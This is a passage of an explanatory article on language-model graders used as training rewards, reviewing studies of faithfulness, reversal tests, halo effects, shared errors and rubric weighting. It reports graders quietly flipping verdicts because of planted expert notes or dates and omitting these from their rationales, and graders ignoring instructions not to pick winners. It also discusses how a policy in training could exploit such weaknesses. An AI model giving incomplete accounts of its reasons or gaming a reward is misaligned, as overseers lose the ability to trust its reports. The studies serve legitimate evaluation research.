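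In another example, an answer about film casts had to include a link to the Wikipedia cast page for *Captain America: Civil War*. The answer named the page and added a footnote but gave no web address. Without the note, the grader accepted this in all three runs, saying the reference implied the address. With the note, it failed the answer all three times, on the grounds that the answer only described the page. The part of the grader's explanation that Brown and colleagues quote doesn't mention the expert. Someone checking it would see a strict but defensible reading of the criterion, backed by accurate evidence, and would have no reason to suspect that the note had caused it.

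Brown and colleagues had other models sort the overturned verdicts by cause. These models classed 75 percent of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67 percent of Sonnet's as over-trust, in which the grader does much the same investigation, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it. Three people who independently labelled 97 overturned verdicts from all four graders put 73 percent in that category. But over-trust covers both the open deference in the database example and the quiet rereading in the film example, and Brown and colleagues don't count how many rationales name the expert. Their results show that recent graders still follow irrelevant notes, but not how often the graders leave those notes out of their reasons.

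Their tests of safeguards also complicate the case for having a grader cite evidence first. Without safeguards, the note overturned 18 percent of Sonnet's correct verdicts. Requiring Sonnet to list the task's requirements and cite a specific observation for each lowered this only to 16 percent. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews lowered it to 5 percent, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30 to 12 percent.

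The contrast with Tapwal and colleagues probably has two causes. First, in Proof-Before-Preference, the grader must score from notes that it can no longer change, whereas Sonnet could still reinterpret its evidence when it reached a verdict. Second, in Brown and colleagues' examples of over-trust, the graders already had the right evidence, so asking for more citations didn't address the problem. Citing evidence makes a verdict easier to check but doesn't ensure that the evidence determined it.

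### Finding out which sentences mattered

A label test works only for influences that somebody thought to test. Attribution methods search more widely by measuring how much each part of the input affects the score. A common one is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. A sentence's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all possible orders of adding the sentences. Suppose a lesson transcript scores 3 with neither of two sentences, 4 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 5 with both. The first sentence adds 1 point if it is added before the second and 2 if it is added after, so its value is 1.5. The second adds 0 points if it is added before the first and 1 if it is added after, so its value is 0.5. The two values sum to the full rise of 2 points.

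Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared SHAP with language models' own accounts of what mattered. They used about 6,000 segments of mathematics lessons from American elementary schools, which trained observers had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. SHAP ranked the sentences that most affected the scores of smaller models trained for this task. Larger language models scored the same segments and, in response to a separate prompt, listed the ten most influential sentences. The researchers then deleted the listed sentences in order and measured how far each deletion moved the score:

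$$\Delta_i = f(x_{-r_{i-1}}) - f(x_{-r_i})$$

Here $f(x_{-r_i})$ is the score after deleting the sentence ranked $i$-th. If a sentence really influenced the score, deleting it should change the score.

Deleting the sentences selected with SHAP typically changed the scores more, and more coherently, than deleting those the language models selected. When the researchers used the sentences from one type of model to test the other type, deleting the SHAP sentences still affected the scores, while deleting the language models' sentences had a limited and inconsistent effect. So the language models were poor at identifying the sentences that drive a score.

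The comparison changes both the method and the model, however. SHAP's choices came from small models trained on the rating task, while the self-reports came from large models given only instructions and examples. The small models may react more strongly to any deletion, though the cross-model results make it less likely that the difference in models explains everything. The large models also listed their sentences in response to a different prompt from the one that produced the score, so the lists are not quite explanations of a score they had just given. Running SHAP and self-report on the same grader, about the same score, would separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

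The deletion test may be more useful to an inspector than the comparison. It works on anything in the prompt, including a date, an expert's note or a heading in the response, and it can reveal influences that nobody suspected. It can't replace a written reason, because it shows that a sentence affected the score but not why. If deleting "Can you explain how you got that?" lowers a teacher's score, the grader may be rewarding the probing question or simply question marks.

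### Old graders, odd labels and short answers

Better models may write more faithful reasons than the graders in these experiments. The graders in the silent-label studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the five graders that rewrote their explanations were small even then. Newer models' verdicts can still be swayed. In Brown and colleagues' results, two Claude models from 2026 followed a false note, and the stronger one followed it more often. It remains open whether newer models' rationales are more faithful. The database example shows that a recent grader can name the influence plainly, but GPT-4o's rate of zero may or may not have risen in a model two generations later.

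The labels are also artificial. In a training run, the grader doesn't normally see a label that dates the response to 1950. But the policy writes the response and can add anything that earns a higher score, including a claim to expertise or a sentence about recent sources. The ads example from Wang and colleagues included a similar claim, in a heading that labelled the ads as under 100 characters. Brown and colleagues point out that graders of agents may also see real notes from earlier reviewers. Artificial labels are a convenient way to detect a weakness that a policy could exploit by other means.

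One could also object that a grader that follows the labels is making a reasonable inference, not an error. A medical explanation from 2025 is more likely to be correct than one from 1950, and a sensible person would give some weight to an expert's review. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the grader to judge correctness and clarity, and didn't tell it to ignore the date. The objection seems right for factual questions but wrong for short stories, where the labels had larger effects on average. Even so, if the date was a good reason to prefer an answer, the grader should have mentioned it in its rationale.

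Each grader in the silent-label studies gave a brief reason, which can't list every influence on its score. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points for clarity, while the other leads by 9 for detail and gets 2 more for its date. The date changes the winner, but a grader asked for its main reason could fairly answer "detail". That rationale would be incomplete but not false.

Brevity can't fully explain the omission, because Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57 percent of its rationales for explanations under the same instructions. Omitting a reason can mislead an inspector as much as stating a false one. The 2 points for the date could matter more in training than the 10 points for clarity if the policy can add a date more easily than it can write clearly. Asking the grader for a longer rationale, or asking whether the date affected the score, might recover the missing reason, and either would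 be easy to add to these experiments.

### A result that would settle the question

A decisive test would compare how often the rationale mentions an influence when it changed the verdict and when it didn't. The overall rate that Marioriyad and colleagues report can mislead because it combines the two groups. For example, two graders might each judge 200 pairs, with the date deciding 60 of them, and mention the date equally often overall, even if only one grader mentions it more often when it decided the verdict.

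| | Date decided the verdict (60 pairs) | Date made no difference (140 pairs) | Overall rate of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 50 mentions | 10 mentions | 30% |
| Grader B | 30 mentions | 70 mentions | 50% |

Grader B has the higher overall rate, but it mentions the date half the time whether or not the date mattered, so its rationales carry no information about the date's influence. When grader A mentions the date, an inspector can be fairly sure that the date decided the verdict, because it did in 50 of the 60 cases where grader A mentioned it.

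To apply to rewards in use, the test would need a grader that developers currently train against, and influences that a policy could produce, such as padding, headings, confident phrasing and claims of authority. Researchers would also have to run each unchanged pair several times, because a grader whose verdicts vary from run to run will sometimes flip even when the pair stays the same. They should keep the influences secret from whoever writes the grader's prompt, since a grader that has been warned about dates may still be swayed by padding. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own safeguards, which they wrote with the expert's note in mind.

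If a grader behaved like A across a range of such influences, its rationales would be good evidence of what the reward favours, and developers could search them for signs of problems during training. If it behaved like B, or like GPT-4o with the dates, reading the rationales would add little to reading the verdicts. It is quite likely that a grader's rationales would accurately report some influences and omit others, in which case developers could rely on them only for the influences they had tested.

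The question doesn't apply to the grader in Rule Based Rewards, which returns a probability without giving reasons. Developers can still test what affects its scores. For example, they can add a claim of expertise to a refusal and check whether the probability of "judgemental language" changes.

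## Does a verdict depend on the criterion and the response?

The label experiments change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and measure whether the verdict changes. They can't show whether the verdict changes when it should. A grader that answered "yes" to everything would do perfectly in all of them, since no date or expert's note could change its answer. If that grader marked a response as accurate, the record would include the criterion, but the criterion wouldn't explain the verdict.

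A named criterion explains a reward only if the grader would have given a different verdict on a response that failed the criterion, or if the criterion were reversed. Researchers can test both by changing the response or the criterion and running the grader again.

### Reversing the response

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) sampled 500 HealthBench conversations and one physician-written criterion for each. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each response separately. The table shows the results for the 493 valid pairs.

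| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 186 | 37.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" both times | 112 | 22.7% |
| Wrong on both | 88 | 17.8% |

The verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each response. Individually, 591 of the 986 verdicts (60 percent) were right. The verdicts therefore depended on the response, but only weakly.

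The 88 pairs in the last row are odd. A grader that ignored the response would give the same verdict twice, so ignoring the response can't explain them. One possible cause is chance, because the researchers ran their models at a setting that leaves a lot of randomness in the output. Another is the test material, since Mistral-7B had to know the correct starting dose of a drug to satisfy a criterion that asked for it. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but don't say whether anyone with medical training did so, and they acknowledge that badly constructed responses or ambiguous criteria may have contributed.

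### Reversing the criterion

In a second experiment, the response stayed the same and Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite. Over 1,000 conversations, the verdict reversed for 16.8 percent of the responses written by Gemma 7B and 32.2 percent of those written by Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures look even worse but are harder to interpret. For Gemma's responses, the grader answered "violated" to both versions of the criterion 82.4 percent of the time. Only 9 percent of its verdicts on Gemma's responses and 19 percent on Llama's were "satisfied," counting both versions. If every rewritten criterion had been the exact negation of the original, the correct figure would be 50 percent, because a response satisfies exactly one of the two.

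The grader may reject nearly everything, but the rewritten criteria may also not have been exact negations. One criterion in the paper requires a response to name a standard second drug for high blood pressure and its correct starting dose. Its rewritten opposite might be "advises against adding a second drug". A vague response that only tells the patient to see a doctor should fail both, and small models write many vague responses. So the low reversal rates can't be read as error rates. A better test would have used plain negations, such as "does not name a second drug with its starting dose".

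### Predicting the verdict without the response

Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of between 80 and 88 percent, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on passes and on failures, so guessing scores 50 percent. The classifiers also beat chance on a set of non-medical research questions. The researchers suggest that the wording of a criterion carries a signal about the verdict, which the grader may be following instead of the response.

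That may be true, but a perfect grader would produce the same pattern, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If small models nearly always advise seeing a doctor and nearly always omit the dose, a classifier can learn to predict success from "doctor" and failure from "dose". The data fit this explanation. Longer criteria, which usually require more, failed more often. Words such as "not" and "fail" were also more common in the criteria marked as not met, and HealthBench includes criteria that describe faults, which a decent response shouldn't meet.

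The researchers recognise the problem of difficulty and try to address it with the two reversal experiments, but both have the weaknesses described above. A more direct control would train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts about the same responses. If the criterion text predicted those verdicts equally well, its ability to predict the grader's verdicts would be no reason to suspect the grader.

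The classifier is still useful as a baseline. If it matches people's verdicts 80 percent of the time without reading any response, the same match rate from a grader doesn't show that the grader read the responses.

### Stable but insensitive

Bagaria and colleagues measured only whether verdicts change when they should, so they can't separate a responsive grader from an erratic one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that researchers have to report two numbers together. Write $J(x)$ for the grader's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ for the text after an edit $T$:

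$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big] \text{ for edits that leave the right verdict unchanged}$$

$$R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big] \text{ for edits that reverse it}$$

A grader that always gives the same verdict has an invariance $S$ of 1 and a sensitivity $R$ of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Neither is useful, although each gets a perfect score on one measure.

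They applied this to a single question, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. Seven graders gave each claim a score, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every grader could be compared at an invariance of at least 0.90. At that level, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. An irrelevant edit changed the verdict about 5 percent of the time and a relevant one about 32 percent. The graders therefore responded to the content of the claim, but about two thirds of the relevant edits left their verdict unchanged.

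The graders were also better at detecting when an edit made a claim cover more cases ("improves performance in all basins" in place of "in this basin") than when it made the claim more certain ("substantially and consistently improves" in place of "may improve"). The gap in sensitivity was 12 points, and it was in the same direction for all seven graders. If a reward included the criterion "does not overstate the evidence", a policy might learn to drop its hedges while keeping its claims narrow.

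The edits were deliberately small, often a word or two, so this was a hard test. The same graders would probably catch an obvious exaggeration more often, but a policy in training can also change in small steps.

### The halo effect

A verdict can also depend on the wrong part of the response. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the *halo effect* in people's ratings of each other. A rater who has a good overall impression tends to score each separate quality too high. If a reward had the same bias, a fluent response would get "yes" for accuracy, completeness and empathy largely because of its fluency, though the record would show three separate reasons.

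The halo effect is hard to measure because good work is often good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese student essays on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the grader and the difficulty of the competency. If a grader that scores an essay above the prediction for grammar also tends to score it above the prediction for argument, its overall impression of the essay is probably affecting both scores. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between these differences from the predictions.

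On the same essay tests, no language model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human raters, and Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the models' halo is larger. An earlier comparison had suggested that it was as large as the raters' or larger, but that comparison used different tests for the people and the models. Scoring each competency in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo. This is an exploratory result by one researcher on student essays, but it supports scoring each criterion separately.

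### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested that precaution on three recent graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The graders made 5,003 judgements, each on one text and one criterion, from nine human-labelled sets. They made each judgement twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request that returned a verdict for each criterion.

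| Grader | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric request was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Accuracy barely changed, and without one set of learner essays the first two gains became small losses. Individual verdicts changed much more than random variation would explain. However, the last column comes from only a tenth of the texts, and the two methods ran eight days apart, so a change to the models could account for some of the difference. On the learner essays, Luna's accuracy for cohesion fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent when it was given the whole rubric, while its accuracy for syntax rose from 13.2 to 30.6 percent. An auditor reading a verdict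 therefore needs to know which other criteria were in the same request. Chen and colleagues warn in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that adding criteria to a rubric creates more ways for them to interfere with one another.

Halving the halo with separate requests may not raise accuracy, because the human labels contain halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine sets, people's ratings of correctness correlate at 0.94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness. A grader that based its correctness verdict on its overall impression would match those labels well. Agreement with people is therefore a poor test for halo. A better test is to insert a factual error into a polished response and check whether only the correctness verdict changes.

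Separate requests are affordable, costing only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much even though 4.9 times as many were needed. They don't remove the problem completely, because the grader still reads the whole response each time, and its polish can affect the verdict.

### Errors that graders share

Asking another grader may not catch a bad verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a *decision model* from the company TypeSafe that gives a probability to each permitted answer and writes no explanation. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets that use rating scales, 84 in all, and looked up what the three language models had answered. Of the language models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

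Some repetition is expected, because graders may all be too strict on the same criterion. The researchers therefore estimated an expected repetition rate of 50.3 percent from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and label. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 94.8 percent of the errors, and the original three repeated 97.2 percent when told to reason for longer. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the observed rate was 86.5 percent and the expected rate was 47.9 percent.

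Confident errors are an extreme sample, and some may not be errors. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the graders may have applied the criteria as written, and the fault would lie in the criteria, which someone could rewrite.

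Two other studies put a number on the overlap. If $k$ graders have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine graders, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten open models, which makes them worth 3.51, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

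This weakens the case for choosing a training grader by its agreement with a panel of other models, as in *Eat Your Precision*. The panel can expose a grader's individual quirks but not an error that the whole panel makes. A policy that learned to exploit such an error would still score well with every grader on the panel.

### Making the grader cite its evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method meant to tie each verdict to the text. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for every text. The grader marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence for it. Code checks that the citations follow the rules for that kind of item. Finally, a statistical step fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the marks to the human scale.

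On the scale used to measure agreement with human scores, 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements lower the result more than small ones. On student essays, GPT-4o mini's agreement was 0.46 when it read the rubric and gave one overall score, and 0.71 with RULERS. Across four datasets and four graders, RULERS did best in 14 of 16 comparisons with other methods.

Only a little of this gain comes from the evidence. Applying the statistical step to the simple overall scores raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.54. Removing only the citations from RULERS lowered its agreement on all four datasets by 0.02 to 0.05, which is about the size of the measurement uncertainty. The graders were also old, from 2024, but Brown and colleagues likewise found that citing evidence did little to protect a newer grader from a false note.

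Agreement was fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reordered or reworded the rubric. This tests invariance, but they did not reverse any criteria to see whether the verdict changed. Code can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the essay but not that it justifies the mark. The citations could still make a reversal test easier, because they identify sentences for an auditor to try removing in a deletion test like Bueno and colleagues'.

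### Which criteria are likely to pass

None of these studies sorts criteria by how well they survive reversal, so the evidence is indirect. The safest criteria are probably those QUBRIC calls constitutive, such as "contains a short apology", because a person can delete the apology and know what the new verdict should be.

Checks for specific content are harder, even when they are narrow. On chemistry answers with yes-or-no criteria written for each question, Rao and Callison-Burch's three language models matched the teaching assistants' marks 76 to 79 percent of the time. The models did worst on scales for general quality. On learner essays, they gave the same level as the human raters 14 to 30 percent of the time, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues 51 percent of the time. On HelpSteer2, the models scored 39 to 55 percent, while giving every response the same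 rating scored 60 percent.

To test an accuracy criterion, an auditor can change a dose from 12.5 to 125 milligrams. The verdict should then reverse, but a grader that doesn't know the correct dose will accept both versions. For a criterion like "maximally helpful", it is hard even to say which small edit should reverse the verdict, and a criterion that nobody can turn into a test does little to constrain the grader.

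### A test to run before training

A team could test each criterion on about 50 responses from the policy it is about to train.

1. Judge each unchanged response several times, to measure chance variation.
2. Make the smallest edit that should reverse the verdict, have a person confirm that it does, and judge again.
3. Make edits that shouldn't matter, such as padding, and judge again.
4. Restore the response, replace the criterion with its exact negation, and judge again.
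5. Check whether the edits in step 2 changed the verdicts on any other criteria that they shouldn't affect, which would be a sign of halo.

If the grader catches 45 of 50 reversals, its sensitivity is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97 percent. That precision is enough to tell a usable criterion from a poor one, but not to rank two good ones. A team that found a sensitivity of 50 percent could split the criterion into narrower ones or use a learned reward model to judge that quality instead.

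The prompt can change too. *MetaRubric* (2026) has a language model change exactly one fact in a prompt, then record whether each criterion stays the same, has a new target or weight, or starts or stops applying. It does this to build rubrics for training, but the record could also serve as an answer key for testing graders. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the changed fact might be that the patient doesn't take a blood thinner. The criterion about warning of an interaction should then stop applying, and a grader that still penalises a response for omitting the warning has not properly accounted for the change in the prompt.

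Testing each of the 21 criteria in Rule Based Rewards with 50 reversals would take about 1,050 edited responses, which a small team could write. If a collection has a new rubric for every prompt, a team could test only a sample of the criteria. They could then estimate how many criteria fail overall, but not identify which of the untested ones do.

The results also become outdated as the policy's responses drift, and the grader may change too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer model versions and found that scoring strictness shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

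## Do the criteria settle the total score?

Even if every criterion in a rubric passes the reversal test, so that an inspector can trust each verdict, training still needs a single number for each response. Someone has to weight the criteria to combine the verdicts into that number. When one response is better on some criteria and worse on others, the weights determine which response scores higher, but many rubrics don't specify them.

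### A rubric without a winner

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A compares walking with taking the bus, while Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
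| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so someone who confirms all eight verdicts still can't tell which response deserved the higher reward.

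Let $x_k$ be +1 if only A meets criterion $k$, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. A's lead under the weights $w$ is $\sum_k w_k x_k$. The rubric supports a winner only if this lead has the same sign under every weighting it allows. If it allows all positive weights, the winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none, a condition known as the strict Pareto rule.

Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for a verdict in which the grader relies on an unstated premise to pick a winner that the rubric doesn't support. The term describes the verdict, not the grader's intentions. Adding a premise isn't wrong in itself. If the grader writes "I am counting all four criteria equally", readers can see the premise and dispute it.

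### Graders that choose a winner anyway

To see how often graders do this, Pan and colleagues generated 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. The five criteria were correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion. In the main test, graders saw only a list of which response was better on each criterion, so they couldn't misread the responses. The researchers told them to mark every conflict as undetermined, and not to infer weights or decide by majority.

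Six open models, running without extended reasoning, handled all 2,855 other pairs correctly. On the conflicts, they broke the ban and chose a winner in 9 percent (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81 percent (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

When the researchers swapped the labels A and B, the six models picked the same response again in only 577 of their 2,233 original choices. GLM-4-9B chose the response labelled A both times in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. All 577 consistent choices favoured the response that won more criteria, which is the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

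Counting the criteria a response wins gives them all equal weight. Suppose a response wins on completeness, format, brevity and the required word, but loses on correctness. With equal weights, it wins by 0.8 to 0.2. With a weight of 0.6 on correctness and 0.1 on each of the others, it loses by 0.4 to 0.6. The graders in this test saw no criterion names, so they couldn't have known whether the lost criterion was correctness or the required word.

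In a separate test, the same six models read the responses and said which was better overall, with no ban. They chose a winner in 97 to 100 percent of the conflicts examined. Pan and colleagues then looked for a single set of weights that would explain each model's choices, but they had to discard between 13 and 32 percent of the choices before any set would fit the rest. Some of the misfit comes from the models' sensitivity to the order of the responses. Even so, the misfit suggests that such a grader may have no fixed weights to report.

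### What reasoning repairs

Switching on extended reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues gave three open models every possible pattern of advantages across five criteria, in both orders and several formats. The models chose an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements. They also got all 3,402 of the clear cases right, so they weren't avoiding errors by never picking a winner. Without reasoning, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, chose a winner in 79 percent of the conflicts in the format most like the earlier test. A developer who writes a rule for combining verdicts can therefore expect a reasoning grader to follow it, at least when the verdicts are given as a clean list.

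If nobody has written a rule for trading off the criteria, reasoning can't supply one. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. When the prompt stated the strict rule, the model never chose a winner. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it chose one in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 cases, or 29.8 percent of the 400, it chose a winner without giving a premise for the choice. Of those 119 answers, 52 contained only the criterion comparisons and a verdict.

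The model picked a winner in 23 of 24 cases where the criteria split four to one, but in only 8 of 148 where they split one to one. Someone with a few hundred of these records could work out that it was mostly counting criteria, but one record would not be enough. The 29.8 percent is not an estimate of how often graders do this in practice, because the tasks were artificial and the researchers changed the answer format along with the rule.

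Reasoning also doesn't ensure that a grader's verdicts match people's. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. Four raters had agreed on which response in each pair was better on each criterion, and each response was better on at least one. Given those verdicts, no pair should have had a winner under the strict rule, but GPT-6.1-sol chose one in 16 of its 45 valid answers. It applied the rule correctly every time, but to its own verdicts on the criteria, which differed from the raters'.

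They then removed the language model and had code apply the strict rule to human ratings. When the code used a rater's own ratings of the criteria, it contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6 percent of 2,707 cases. When it used the average ratings of the three other people who judged the same pair, it did so in 28.8 percent. The 0.6 percent is probably too low because of the halo effect in people's ratings. Still, the gap is large, even though the code applied the formula exactly in both cases.

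### A fixed sum or the grader's own total

Developers can settle the trade-off between criteria before training by fixing a formula, as Mu and colleagues did with the linear sum in Rule Based Rewards. The weights are then written down, even though they may be poor. Developers can instead leave the total to the grader, as ARGO's later rubrics did for the reward models it described.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning criteria into a total score. The explicit version took a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The implicit version told the grader to "consider all rubrics holistically" and give one rating from 1 to 10. Training with the implicit version produced a better policy.

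The ibuprofen rubric from earlier shows what an inspector gives up with implicit scoring. Under the explicit version, a response that omits only the bleeding warning scores 0.66, and anyone can trace the missing 0.34 to that criterion. Under the implicit version, the same response might get a 7. The grader may have missed the omission, treated it as minor, or let good writing make up for it. A developer would need a different fix in each case, but the only record is the 7. The inspector can edit the response and run the grader again, but that tests the grader's behaviour from outside, much as one would test a learned reward model.

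The importance labels also do little to settle the total score. The implicit grader receives criteria labelled "essential" or "optional", but no formula ties its rating to those labels. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, dropping the labels did not lower the trained policy's score. A reader who assumes the reward favoured the "essential" criteria could easily be wrong.

There are good reasons to think the grader's total might be better. Under the explicit formula, a response to the ibuprofen question that gets everything else right but advises the patient to stop the blood thinner fails one pitfall criterion and scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. That is higher than the 0.66 for a response that merely omits the warning. A grader reading the whole rubric can treat the dangerous advice as disqualifying, but in a weighted sum enough merits will always offset a fault. Pan and colleagues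 acknowledge this limit in their analysis and say that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules.

But a developer can add a veto, such as one line that caps the reward at 0.2 for any response that advises stopping the medicine. That would fix this case and stay readable. Gunjal and colleagues didn't test anything like that. They assigned one set of numbers by hand, list the lack of other weighting schemes among the study's limitations, and say explicit weights can be hard to tune. Their result shows that a grader's overall judgement beat one untuned formula, which is weaker evidence against formulas than it first appears.

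Pan and colleagues recommend that the grader judge the criteria, code combine the verdicts, and a log record any added weighting. They compared a grader that judged only the criteria with one that also gave the overall verdict. Agreement with people's ratings of the criteria was about the same (50.5 against 50.7 percent for one model, 52.2 against 51.7 for another). The samples were small (200 and 120 pairs), but there was no sign that asking only for separate verdicts makes those verdicts worse.

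A team that can't agree on exact weights can declare a range for each one. Pan and colleagues tested this on 30,425 human comparisons from the HUMAINE dataset, in which people rated four criteria and named an overall winner. The strict rule alone decided 78.0 percent of the comparisons. Requiring each criterion to count for between 20 and 40 percent of the total decided another 756, or 2.5 percent. The rule's choice contradicted the person's in 3.9 percent of these new cases, which is not a bad error rate but is higher than the 0.9 percent among the cases the strict rule decided. These real comparisons also contain far fewer hard conflicts than the artificial test did.

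### A weight that teaches nothing

Even a fixed, published formula doesn't show how strongly each criterion affects training, because the trainer uses only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. In an example with invented numbers, the policy writes four answers to the ibuprofen question, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria that each answer meets.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
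|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the mechanism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays under 200 words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total minus the average of 6.25 | | +1.75 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

Deleting the criterion about bleeding changes the totals to 3, 2, 0 and 0 and lowers the average to 1.25, but the bottom row stays the same. It would also stay the same if the criterion's weight were 50. Dividing by the total weight, as Gunjal and colleagues do, makes no difference because the trainer later divides by the group's spread. The two heaviest criteria account for 8 of the 11 points but have no effect on this training step, which teaches the policy to explain the mechanism and keep it short.

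Of these two inactive criteria, the safer painkiller is the more worrying. The developers published a weight of 3 for it and presumably think that training encourages it, but training can't encourage something that no sampled answer contains. The bleeding warning is inactive because every answer already includes it, and it would become active again as soon as one didn't. If answer 3 left the warning out, the totals would be 8, 7, 0 and 5, and answer 3 would drop to 5 points below the average. A large weight on something the policy already does therefore helps guard against the policy ceasing to do it.

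In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026), Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI measured how common this is. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from their own collection of questions about images. GPT-5.4-mini judged every criterion on every response. Between 17 and 26 percent of the criteria were *saturated*, meaning every response met them, and 20 to 33 percent were *dead*, meaning none did, so only about half could affect training.

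They call a criterion's share of the weight within its category its *training pressure*, and found that 45 to 51 percent of this pressure went to saturated or dead criteria. The name is a little confusing, since pressure on a dead criterion doesn't push the policy anywhere. The weights people assigned were essentially uncorrelated with whether criteria were active, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria were inactive.

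Whether a criterion is dead also depends on how many responses the trainer samples. If the policy meets it 5 percent of the time, about 44 percent of groups of 16 responses will contain no success. A dead criterion can therefore become active by chance, or with a larger group, without any change to the rubric.

A faulty grader can produce the same pattern. If it answers "yes" to an accuracy criterion whatever the response contains, the criterion looks saturated and drops out of training. An inspector would need the reversal test, because pass rates alone can't distinguish a policy that is always accurate from a grader that never checks.

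The number of criteria also affects the total score. In Scale AI's image collection, the average truthfulness criterion had a weight of 3.58 and the average visual perception criterion 3.40. But there were about three times as many perception criteria, so in a plain sum perception would account for roughly 32 percent of the total weight and truthfulness 11 percent. Splitting a vague criterion into three narrow ones makes the verdicts easier to check, but it also triples the criterion's weight unless the developer lowers the individual weights.

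### Moving the weight during training

POW3R, a method by Tyagi and colleagues, shifts weight towards the criteria that currently separate the policy's responses. It first gives each category of criteria an equal share of the reward, so that a category's share doesn't depend on how many criteria it contains. After each pass through the data, it calculates the pass rate $p_j$ for each criterion on each prompt and the variance of the verdicts, $v_j = p_j(1-p_j)$. The variance is 0 when every response passes (a saturated criterion) or every response fails (a dead one), and it peaks at 0.25 when half the responses pass.

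The method multiplies each human weight $w_j$ by a factor $\alpha_j$, which starts at 1. The target for the factor is

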